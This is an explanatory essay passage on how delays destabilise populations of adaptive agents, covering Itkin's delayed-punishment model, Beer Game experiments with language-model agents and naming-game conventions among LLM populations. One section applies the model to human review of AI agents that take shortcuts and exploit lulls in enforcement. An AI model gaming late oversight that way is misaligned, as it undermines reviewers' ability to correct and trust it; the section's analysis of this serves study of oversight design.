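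Itkin's formula does not fully support his claim that, for any net advantage a below the cost of punishment C, the critical delay falls as a rises. As a approaches C, the factor 1 − a/C approaches zero, so the response weakens and the critical delay grows without limit. In the example, with x* held at 0.5, the critical delay is shortest when a is half of C.

Past the critical delay, the population cycles around x* instead of moving to one extreme. The swings are small when the delay is only slightly too long and get larger as it grows. This change from a steady state to a cycle is called a Hopf bifurcation. Itkin proves that, for every S-shaped curve of this kind with an equilibrium between 0 and 1, the cycles that appear just past the critical delay are stable and their size grows smoothly from zero. When he solved the full equation numerically for a case with a critical delay of about 0.47,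 the cycles began at the delay given by the formula.

### Delay in a simulation of 240 agents

The equation treats the population as one well-mixed mass. Itkin then built a simulation of 240 agents in six communities of 40, with most links inside a community. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, which counted as 0, 1 or 2 units of activity. More activity brought a larger reward, but a larger loss if the agent was punished. It also raised the alarm level, which was the population's average activity, weighted towards more visible agents. The chance of punishment depended on the alarm level Δ steps earlier.

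Three kinds of agent faced this institution in separate runs. Fixed-policy agents ignored it and acted at random, with an 8% chance of radical behaviour at each step. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' influence and whether they had just been punished, but had no longer-term memory. Learning agents used Q-learning, so each kept a table of how much reward each action had brought in each situation it could recognise. They chose a random action 8% of the time and the best action in the table otherwise.

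Itkin ran every combination of agent and delay 50 times, with a sharpness of 10. He labelled a run "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at any moment in its second half. The average radical share over that half never exceeded 30% in any of these runs, so the populations swung high and came back, as the theory predicts, instead of staying high.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
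|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents provide the cleanest test. All 50 of their runs were stable without delay, so only the delay can explain the change. In a finer series of runs, the shift from mostly stable to mostly runaway came between two steps of delay, where 90% of runs were still stable, and three steps, where 62% were runaway. The 2.5 in the worked example falls within this range by coincidence, because steps in the simulation do not correspond to time units in the equation.

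The fixed-policy agents' result was almost inevitable, because they never respond to punishment and so have no feedback loop for the delay to destabilise. Their runs serve as a control and are not evidence that unresponsive agents are safe.

The results for the learning agents are harder to interpret, because only about 42% of their runs were stable even with no delay; 10% were runaway and the rest oscillated. Itkin points to the agents' continual exploration as the cause. Delay reduced stability further, though more gradually than it did for the reactive agents. Itkin concludes that learning partly protects a population, because an agent that remembers past punishments doesn't take advantage of every lull in enforcement.

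Memory may well be the reason, but the experiment does not isolate it. The learning agents also acted at random some of the time, and Itkin lists random exploration among the things that dampen oscillation in the simulation. Testing reactive agents with the same amount of randomness would help separate the two explanations. The size of the gap also depends on the threshold for "runaway". At a delay of 20, the reactive agents' rate was 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%, although the order of the three kinds of agent stayed the same.

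As predicted, greater sharpness led to more runaway runs. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, their share rose from 16% to 64% when Itkin raised k from 3 to 40, and half of the increase came between k = 7 and k = 10. The simulated populations deteriorated gradually, although the equation has an abrupt boundary between stable and unstable. Swings in an institution close to its limit might therefore worsen slowly and look like ordinary fluctuation.

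### Cases in which delay does no harm

Other models never oscillate, however long the delay. In *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, Alboszta and Miękisz (2004) put two different delays into the same game. Each of the game's two strategies does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture of the two.

In one version, players copy whichever strategy scored higher some time ago, and the population oscillates only if the delay is long. In the continuous form, which Tao and Wang had analysed in 1997, the critical delay is again π/2 divided by the response strength. If a player scores 1 for differing from the opponent and 0 for matching, the critical delay is π, or about 3.1 time units.

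In the other version, the players act on current information but their offspring join the game late, and the mixture is stable however long the delay. The newcomers reflect an old state of the population, but their mix of strategies always lies between that state and the equilibrium, or exactly at the equilibrium. They may therefore move the population toward the equilibrium too slowly, but they can't move it past. Late information gives players only a direction, so they keep adopting a strategy after it has lost its advantage, which can carry the population past the equilibrium.

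A delay that causes no oscillation can still change where a population ends up. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (Fic, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) models two strategies whose offspring have different delays. The strategy with the longer delay became less common, and in some games the equilibrium moved.

Iijima reached a similar conclusion for another class of models in *On delayed discrete evolutionary dynamics* (2012). Itkin cites this paper as a case in which a mixed equilibrium stays stable whatever the delay, and takes it as evidence that the effect of delay depends on the model. An earlier article, *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability*, considers populations that change in discrete rounds, where only some players have late information. In that setting, more delay does not always make the equilibrium less stable.

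The shower rule shows how that can happen. With an up-to-date reading, a correction of three times the error overshoots by more each time. If a quarter of every correction is based on the previous reading and the rest on the current one, the same rule settles, and the stability limit rises from two times the error to four. The delayed part of each correction comes one round later, after the error has changed sign, so it offsets some of the overshoot. If the whole correction is based on the previous reading, the limit drops to one times the error.

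When change is continuous instead of in rounds, prompt information never causes instability, and the rule is simpler. According to *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017), an equilibrium stays stable for any delay if at most half of the interactions are delayed. The same reasoning applies to Itkin's simplified equation. If three quarters of the response in the worked example were late and one quarter prompt, the critical delay would rise from 2.5 to about 4.3 time units. If half were prompt, there would be no critical delay.

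Ecologists have found much the same with interacting species. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*, report that delayed effects between species only slow the approach to equilibrium, while delayed effects within a species can start oscillations. Pigani et al. (2022), in *Delay effects on the stability of large ecosystems*, note that delays don't change a classic stability limit for large ecosystems as long as each species responds promptly to its own numbers. In both cases, each species' prompt response to itself keeps the system steady. Itkin's institution has no such prompt response, because all the restraint in his equation is delayed.

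### Slowing the agents down

In August 2026, a proof from control theory appeared to go further. Jeong, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Emergent Behavior Is Robust to Communication Delays*, showed that a network of differing agents can keep its collective behaviour under constant delays of any size, provided the agents are slow enough. In their model, the state of agent i changes according to

dx_i/dt = ε f_i + Σ_j a_ij (x_j(t − d_ij) − x_i(t))

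Here f_i is what the agent would do on its own, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that slows that behaviour down. The sum runs over the agent's neighbours. Each neighbour's state arrives d_ij time units late, and the agent moves toward it with strength a_ij. If ε is small enough, all the agents end up close to a common path, which follows the average of what the individual agents would do. The remaining gaps are at most proportional to ε.

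The delays still slow the whole group, to 1/(1 + A) of its speed without delays, where A is the total of strength times delay over all the links, divided by the number of agents. Jeong and colleagues illustrate the result with six agents in a ring, three of which would move off without limit if left alone. Each responds to one neighbour with a strength of 2. Strong coupling is the standard way to keep such agents together, but delays of up to one time unit prevented it from synchronising them. Slowing the agents synchronised them under the same delays. The average delay was about half a time unit, so A was about 1 and the group moved at roughly half its speed without delays.

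Much of the apparent conflict between the proof and Itkin's model comes from the phrase "any size". Jeong and colleagues fix the longest delay first and then choose how slow the agents must be. Slowing the agents also works in Itkin's equation, where reducing them to a tenth of their speed divides b by ten and raises the critical delay in the example from 2.5 to 25. Delayed information does less damage when agents are slow because less has changed by the time it is used.

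The remaining difference is what holds each system steady. Jeong and colleagues assume that the average of the agents' own tendencies would bring the group back to a common path without any messages, and these tendencies act on current states. The late messages only have to keep the agents together. They draw each agent toward a value its neighbour recently had, which cannot carry it outside the range of recent values. In Itkin's model, the agents tend to take the profitable action, and only the late signal holds them back. Jeong and colleagues' proof also requires constant delays and a network in which influence can travel from every agent to every other.

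### Oversight that acts late

Human oversight of AI agents often resembles Itkin's institution more than the network of Jeong and colleagues. Agents have an incentive to take shortcuts, such as a faster finish or a higher score, and people restrain them after seeing the results. If the agents adapt to enforcement, Itkin's model may have several implications for reviewers who respond late.

Review can become destabilising without getting any slower. Suppose reviewers take a day to notice a habit and respond, and the agents once took weeks to change their habits. If new agents change theirs within hours, the same one-day delay may exceed the critical value and cause oscillation. The reviewers would then see their rules work, fail and work again, and might blame the rules rather than the delay.

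In the model, responding more decisively to such swings makes them worse, because the system tolerates less delay when the response is sharper. A reviewer who cannot act sooner does better to tighten and relax standards gradually, although this slows the reaction to a real change for the worse.

The time a person takes to read is only one source of delay. *Implementation Filters and Delay-Budget Instability in Coupled Replicator–Mutator Dynamics* (Omelchenko, 2026) models two opposed populations that observe each other late and then take further time to put their decisions into effect. Both delays can count towards the limit of what the system tolerates. In the worked example, if a change in strictness takes effect gradually, with about 63% of it in place after one time unit, the longest tolerable delay in observation falls from 2.5 to about 2.0 time units. Reviewing in batches has a similar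 effect, because each decision stays in force while the information behind it ages. Itkin found that the margin of stability shrank as the time between updates in his equation grew.

Better judgement about how hard to punish may not make up for late information. Itkin replaced the fixed institution with one that learned how hard to punish but saw the same delayed signals. With learning agents and a delay of six steps, runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, but runs with smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs of each kind, the drop in runaway runs could be due to chance. A fast signal, even a crude one, looks more promising in theory, because the critical delay rises as more of the response becomes fast.

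None of this shows that deployed language models oscillate under human review. Itkin's learning agents could distinguish 36 situations and choose among three actions, but they could not plan, discuss the rules with each other or coordinate. The institution watched a single average with a constant delay, whereas real reviewers see individual cases after delays that vary. This variation also matters. *Medium Entropy Reduction and Instability in Stochastic Systems with Distributed Delay* describes systems whose stability depends on the spread of delays, even if the average delay stays the same.

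It is also unclear which of the three kinds of agent a language model resembles. A model that is never told whether reviewers rejected its work is close to a fixed-policy agent. If its prompt includes the latest enforcement notices, it may behave like a reactive agent, even though its training has ended. If it keeps notes on past rejections, or its developer retrains it on them, it is closer to a learning agent. At a delay of 20 steps, the simulated rates were 0% for fixed-policy agents, 96% for reactive agents and 66% for learning agents, so the type of agent could matter more than the length of the delay.

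An operator can easily read the delay in review from the logs, but estimating the response strength would take an experiment. The operator would have to change the strictness of review for some agents and not for others, then measure how much and how quickly their behaviour changed.

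## How do small differences grow along a chain of agents?

In a chain of agents, each agent can respond late to the late response of the one before it. Researchers first studied this pattern in supply chains. In the 1950s, a General Electric appliance factory in Kentucky would run three shifts a day, seven days a week, then lay off half its workers two or three years later. Managers blamed business cycles. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), simulated the factory by hand and found that its own production decisions would cause such swings even if customers always bought the same amount. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) describes how this exercise grew into the best-known teaching game in system dynamics.

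Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships goods to the stage below and decides how many cases of beer to order from the stage above. The factory orders from its own production line. Orders take time to travel upstream, and deliveries take about two weeks to come back. In a common version, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case on backlog, which the player owes but cannot yet ship, costs $1.00. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. Together they try to minimise the chain's total cost.

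Customers usually buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on. That one increase is enough to produce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow at each stage upstream. In a 1958 article and his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, Forrester attributed the swings to ordinary stock policies and delays. A retailer who sells more has to replace the extra cases and also rebuild its stock, so its orders rise by more than its sales. The wholesaler mistakes the whole increase for customer demand and adds a further increase to its own orders. In Forrester's model, a 10% rise in retail sales made orders oscillate, with larger and later peaks at each stage upstream.

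### Forgetting what is already on order

John Sterman, also at MIT, looked for the cause in the players' decisions. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper whose published version followed in 1989, he showed that a simple rule described people's orders well:

order = expected sales + α × (desired stock − stock) + β × (desired goods on order − goods on order)

Orders cannot fall below zero. α measures how strongly a player reacts to a gap in stock, and β measures the reaction to a gap in the goods still on their way. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to these goods. He compares the players to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

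Suppose a retailer sells 4 cases a week, wants 12 in stock and waits three weeks for each delivery. One week it sells 4 extra cases, leaving 8 in stock. The table compares a retailer that ignores goods on order (α = 1, β = 0) with one that counts them in full (α = 1, β = 1).

| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | Order | Stock, counting goods on order | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
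| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The forgetful retailer orders the missing 4 cases three times. Its stock then climbs to 20 cases, so it stops ordering for four weeks and runs short again. Stock next peaks in week 16, at 28 cases. The correction comes late, as in the shower example, and the same stability limit of about 62% of the gap each week applies. The wholesaler receives orders that range from 0 to 12 cases, although customers have bought a steady 4 cases a week since the first disturbance.

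Most of Sterman's players blamed outside events for the swings. That belief makes it harder to learn from the game, because a player who thinks customers are erratic has no reason to change their own ordering.

### Language models in the four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models. Each agent saw its stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery. In the sample prompt for the retailer, goods on order appear only in an optional field. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, using the same prompts and customer demand every time.

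| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The paper's text gives its highest value as 45%, but the table gives 52%, which matches the costs listed there.

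The human benchmark comes from student teams at Georgia Tech. Six teams with usable 25-week results had an average cost of about $6,239, though the paper reports $6,739. Their costs ranged from $1,582.50, almost exactly Qwen's average, to $14,755. The researchers excluded a seventh team, whose cost rose from about $6,300 to almost $80,000 in the last five weeks.

Long and colleagues' headline cost reduction of up to 80% comes from a 20-week game in which Qwen had both a budget limit and information about customer demand. That game cost $652, compared with an average of $3,207 for student teams. A few very expensive teams raised the student average. Compared with the median team's $1,735, the reduction is 62%.

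The choice of model mattered more than any other condition the researchers varied, and larger models were not always better. Qwen-3 4B, which had the lowest costs, is the smallest of the three. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Stronger models have since been released, so these costs are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

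### Are models calmer than people?

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, used teams of four identical models in a slightly different game. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, and each team played 32 games of 20 rounds. All the teams showed the bullwhip effect. The table compares the variance of their orders with the variance of people's orders in two laboratory studies of the same game.

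| Players | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are much more stable than people. The means support this, but the medians are close, and GPT-4.1's is higher than the Dallas players'. The typical model therefore orders about as erratically as the typical person, but no model orders thousands of cases, as a few people do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in language models given the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, including the Beer Game. The models often reproduced the average effects but missed the spread and extremes of human behaviour.

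In every configuration, the models gave too little weight to goods already on order, the same weakness that Sterman identified in people. A simple formula that tracked recent demand and counted incoming shipments produced no significant bullwhip effect in the same game, so the chain's structure did not make amplification inevitable.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced a single upstream agent with a stronger model, that agent's own costs fell, but the costs of the whole chain rose. The stronger model still received only distorted orders and responded in ways that suited its own stage. Placing it at the retailer, the only stage that receives real demand, brought a modest improvement. Using the stronger model at all four stages worked best, cutting the total cost from about 751 to 487 for the DeepSeek models and from 642 to 567 for the GPT models.

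Instructions can also change the size of the swings. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), agents told to avoid running out of stock amplified orders the most, while those told to balance the cost of stock against the cost of backlog amplified them the least. An operator who asks each agent to be careful may therefore make the group less stable, because a safety margin at one stage looks like extra demand at the next.

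### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured across weeks within one game, so it cannot show whether the same chain would behave the same way if run again. Long and colleagues therefore define "agent bullwhip" as the growth of differences between repeated runs with identical demand, prompts and rules. For each stage and week, they take the variance of the orders across all 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs if this variance grows from one stage to the next upstream, or from one week to the next at the same stage.

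In the runs with Qwen, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same every time, the wholesaler's differed noticeably, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. At each upstream stage, the differences also widened as the weeks passed, so practice within a game did not make the agents more consistent. An unusual order changes the stock and backlog that the agent sees later, so if two runs differ by a few cases in week 5, their agents face different problems in week 10.

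When demand varies as well, the total variance of an order, q, has two parts:

Var(q) = Var(average order for each demand path) + average of Var(orders under the same demand path)

The variance in an agent's orders has a demand-driven part, which comes from changes in customer demand, and a decision-driven part, which comes from the agent ordering differently under the same demand. Suppose a factory orders 10 cases on average when demand is low and 14 when it is high, and both are equally likely. The demand-driven variance is 4. If its orders also vary from run to run with a variance of 9 at either level of demand, the total is 13, and most of it would remain even if every stage knew customer demand perfectly.

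To isolate the variation caused by the agents' decisions, the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases every week. The orders still differed between runs, and the differences again grew upstream and over time. Since demand was constant, the agents must have created all of this variation.

In a simplified model, small differences in orders can grow along the chain even if every stage counts its goods on order. Each stage updates its forecast of incoming orders, giving a weight λ to the latest one, and aims to have enough stock and goods on order to cover θ weeks of the forecast. One extra case in an incoming order then raises the stage's own next order by 1 + θλ cases, one to replace the case and θλ because the target has risen. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.1, an extra case from the retailer becomes 1.3 at the wholesaler, 1.69 at the distributor and about 2.2 at the factory. Each stage then orders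 slightly less than usual for a while.

If every stage adds its own small random errors of equal size, the formula that Long and colleagues prove gives the factory at least ten times the retailer's run-to-run variance. The proof assumes that errors at different stages and in different weeks are independent and that orders can be negative. Real language models may not follow such a rule, but the formula shows that modest errors at each stage are enough to make orders vary much more at the factory than at the retailer.

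This growth also helps explain how average costs can be low even when the worst cases are dangerous. Even a perfect team has to pay to hold some stock, so costs have a minimum, but they can rise almost without limit. Most runs stay near the minimum, but occasionally an unlucky early order grows as it moves up the chain. If 29 games cost $1,000 and one costs $10,000, the average is still only $1,300. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 37% below that of the students, yet its worst run cost more than four of the six student teams spent.

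A company runs its real supply chain only once, so the average over many runs offers it little protection. Thirty runs may also miss the danger, because a failure that happens in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

### Why voting did not help

An easy way to make a language model's output more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order, but the runs still differed widely and some orders were still extreme. Using the median instead gave similar results.

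They conclude that the model has no reliable rule for managing stock, so more samples repeat the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog. This can be only part of the explanation, because a bad rule that always gave the same answer would produce the same expensive game every time. The votes must also have left some randomness for the chain to enlarge. For example, if a model is equally likely to order 8 cases or 12, a vote over 100 samples still comes out at 8 in about half the runs and 12 in the others.

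Other ways of combining a model's answers have produced equally uneven results. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) let a model play only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other stages, and compared nine methods of organising the model's reasoning. One method, in which several copies of the model discuss the problem and agree on an answer, was the cheapest of the nine for DeepSeek-V3 and the most expensive for GPT-4.1.

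### Budget limits and shared information

A spending limit, which kept each agent's orders within a fixed budget, was more effective. Separately, Long and colleagues tried a coordinating agent that told every stage what customers were buying that week. The table shows how each measure affected average costs in 20-week games.

| Model | Cost without help | Budget limit | Customer demand shared |
|---|---|---|---|
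| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | −39% | −38% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −25% | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | −41% | −25% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | −3% | −7% |

The paper's appendix labels the last row Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, while its text attributes the same results to Qwen-3 4B.

The budget limit works by capping panic buying. An agent that has run out of stock and wants to order 200 cases can order only what its budget allows, so the stage above receives a smaller order. The limit doesn't improve the agent's judgement, but it makes its worst mistakes smaller. Qwen gained little on average in the 20-week game because it rarely placed panic orders. In the longer game, where errors have more time to grow, the limit cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%.

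The limit was easy to choose in this experiment because the researchers knew total customer demand in advance and let each agent spend up to twice that amount. In a real business, a tight limit could prevent an agent from responding to a genuine surge in demand, while a loose one would allow most of the panic buying.

Sharing customer demand addresses a different part of the problem, because upstream agents no longer have to guess what customers want from orders that other agents have already distorted. The agents may still respond inconsistently to this better information, so variance from their own decisions can remain. The effects of the two measures also overlap. The cost with GPT-5 mini was $1,608 under the budget limit alone and $1,596 under both measures.

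More information did not always help. A five-week history of demand, with an analysis of how much it varied, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and on goods in transit helped little and often strengthened the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted the models.

Two other studies found the opposite. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, showing every agent the stock and backlog of all four stages reduced order variance for all four models. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), information about the other stages cut one measure of Qwen-2.5's amplification from 13.78 to 4.45, but it also led GPT-4o to copy the other stages' orders.

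Differences in the prompts may explain some of the conflict. Jiang and colleagues told agents with shared information to make "globally optimal decisions", but told agents without it only to minimise cost. The improvement could therefore come from the information, the different goal or both. In Long and colleagues' study, a small change of wording, telling agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and stock costs instead of total costs, cut costs by 44% with GPT-4o mini. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their own figures show costs rising by 22% with GPT-5 mini and 70% with Qwen.

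### Training on the game

The largest improvement came from further training, which Long and colleagues tested on Qwen-3 4B. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that turn out well. The model played all four roles in groups of complete games with randomly generated customer demand. An algorithm called GRPO compared each order with those the same role placed in the same week of the other games. An order became more likely if the costs from that week to the end of the game were lower than average.

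Counting later costs matters because an excessive order looks harmless when an agent places it and fills the warehouse only weeks later. This table compares the results in the 25-week game. The figures for the budget limit are calculated from the reported percentage reductions.

| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
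| Original with budget limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| After training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The budget limit and the training were equally good at reducing variation relative to the average cost. But the trained model had lower costs, and even without the limit, no stage ordered 100 or more cases in a week. Adding the budget limit to the trained model improved results only slightly.

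Training a separate model for each of the four roles, each on its own costs, did not stop the extreme orders, and the chain cost more than it did with the original model. Long and colleagues attribute the difference from shared training to system-wide cost information. But in their best version of shared training, they also judged each order by the costs of the agent that placed it. The clearer difference is that in shared training a single model learned from all four roles, so shared experience may have mattered more than a shared goal.

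The trained model's results show that randomness in language models does not make the instability unavoidable. But the researchers tested the model in the same four-stage game it was trained on, with different demand, so the training might not carry over to a chain with other delays, more suppliers or partners that use different models.

### From cases of beer to software

The closest match in software is the amount of work agents request from one another. Suppose a planning agent in the invented software team sees ten open faults and assigns a repair agent to each. An hour later the faults are still open because the fixes are waiting for tests, so it assigns ten more agents, which correspond to the second dinner in the restaurant example. When the duplicate fixes arrive together, they fill the testing queue, and the longer wait prompts even more requests.

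In principle, a software team can avoid this more easily than a brewery, because a shared list can show every agent what is already in progress. But Jiang and colleagues' agents gave too little weight to goods on order even when they could see the stock and backlog of every stage. A longer prompt may therefore not be enough, and a planning agent may need a fixed rule, such as allowing only one open repair per fault.

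The comparison with beer orders is weaker for the content of the work, because a misunderstood requirement is not a quantity that can grow by some factor at each stage. It may disappear when a later agent rewrites the text, or it may lead to a completely different program. Repeated runs can still drift apart, as they did in the committees of language models, but the formulas for stocks and orders do not predict how fast.

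Software also offers checks that the Beer Game lacks. A program passes or fails a test regardless of what the previous agent believed, so a good test can stop an error in the middle of the chain. Every agent can also easily read the customer's original request instead of relying on a summary of a summary. Sharing customer demand lowered costs for all four models in Long and colleagues' table, so sharing the original request is promising for software too, though their experiment did not test this with text.

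Software chains are rarely a simple line of four, however. One agent may pass work to ten others, which all send their results to a single tester, and faults found at the end go back to the beginning. As with the simulated traders, the ten agents' errors average out only if they differ. A software team's output also changes its own future workload, unlike in the Beer Game, where customers keep buying 8 cases a week whatever the factory does. A surge that reaches the end of a software chain can therefore start again at the front.

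## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from tests of one agent?

Long and colleagues had to run whole supply chains repeatedly to learn how their agents behaved together. Testing a single agent is much easier, because an operator can describe a situation and ask for its choice thousands of times. Experiments with simple games suggest that such tests can predict what a group will do, but only if they cover the situations that agents face inside the group.

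### The naming game

In the naming game, pairs of agents try to pick the same name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes games played in groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one letter from the same list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then sees its partner's letter.

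An agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a group, so the agent cannot detect that its partners change. The agent earns no points for agreement beyond the pair.

The groups nevertheless developed a convention, a shared choice that works because everyone else makes it too. Matches are rare at first, but agents usually repeat a letter that has just matched and switch to their partner's letter after a failure. A letter that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches and gains more users. This reinforcing loop ends when the whole group uses one letter. With three of the four models, groups reached a convention within about 15 rounds. Groups using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

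Barrie and Törnberg objected that language models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known ending. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they asked interpreted the prompt as a game against a single opponent. The best strategy in such a game is to repeat the first letter that matches. In a group, this would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. Since the agents did agree, they must have adjusted to new partners. This is a good answer about the agreement itself, but training data may still influence which letter the group chooses.

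### A bias that appears on the third move

If all ten letters were equally attractive, each would win about a tenth of the games. Some won far more often, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly started with A, and their groups settled on A. But groups of agents based on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still settled on some of the ten letters more often than others, even though the individual agents had no detectable preference among them on their first move.

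To find the source, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M and recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to each possible history. It picked M 50.8% of the time on its first choice and 48.7% on its second, and neither rate differs reliably from 50%. The table shows the chance that its third choice is the letter its last partner used.

| First two interactions | If the last partner used M | If the last partner used Q |
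|---|---|---|
| Missed twice | 85% | 45% |
| Missed, then matched | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched, then missed | 94% | 84% |
| Matched twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent without a preference would have the same figure in both columns. This one switches to M more readily than to Q, mainly after two misses. Averaged over all eight histories, it chooses M 56% of the time, and nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row. This small preference grows in the group because agents meet M more often, match on it more often and keep using it.

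Testing one choice by an agent with no history would miss this bias. But the table also comes from tests of one agent, with various histories written into its prompt, so someone who knew which histories to try could detect the bias without testing a group.

### Critical mass

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how hard it is to change a group's convention. They took groups that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always use the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the whole group switch. With fewer, the group ends up using a mixture of the two letters, because the committed agents never switch.

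Experiments with people have put the critical mass at about 25%, and theoretical models at 10–40%. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% (1 agent out of 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67% (16 out of 24) for Llama 2 70B. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 group was twice as large and its agents remembered three interactions instead of five.

The critical mass also depends on which letter the group has agreed on. Overturning agreement on the letter that a group tends to favour takes more committed agents than overturning agreement on the less favoured one. With Llama 3.1, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed without any committed agents.

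Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, confirmed with four other models that the critical mass depends on the model and on the two competing conventions. In groups based on a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could replace one particular word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. The critical mass also varied with group size, but stabilised once the group was large enough.

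The length of a trial can also affect the result. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents moving among agents that followed a fixed rule of adopting whatever behaviour had been most common around them. In most versions, the committed agents eventually converted everyone. This happened faster the more they moved, and no other factor sped it up as much. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most of their groups 30 rounds to switch, so a longer trial might have produced lower figures.

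### The same agents in groups of different sizes

Most experiments compare one agent with a group of a single size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) varied the size from two agents to a million. The agents played the naming game with two words at a time, using eleven pairs such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short".

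Asking a language model for every choice of a million agents would be impractical, so the researchers asked each model once for its probabilities in every situation an agent could be in. When two agents each choose one of two words, their interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five interactions can take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. Simulated agents then drew their choices from the recorded probabilities. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those of agents that queried the model directly.

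The four models were GPT-4o, Phi-4, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, Llama agents tested alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay". Between "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with almost the same preferences, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

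The outcome became more certain as groups grew. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome. In a medium-sized group, both chance and the bias in the agents' responses affect the outcome, and some runs take a long time to settle. In a large group, chance averages out, so the bias determines the outcome.

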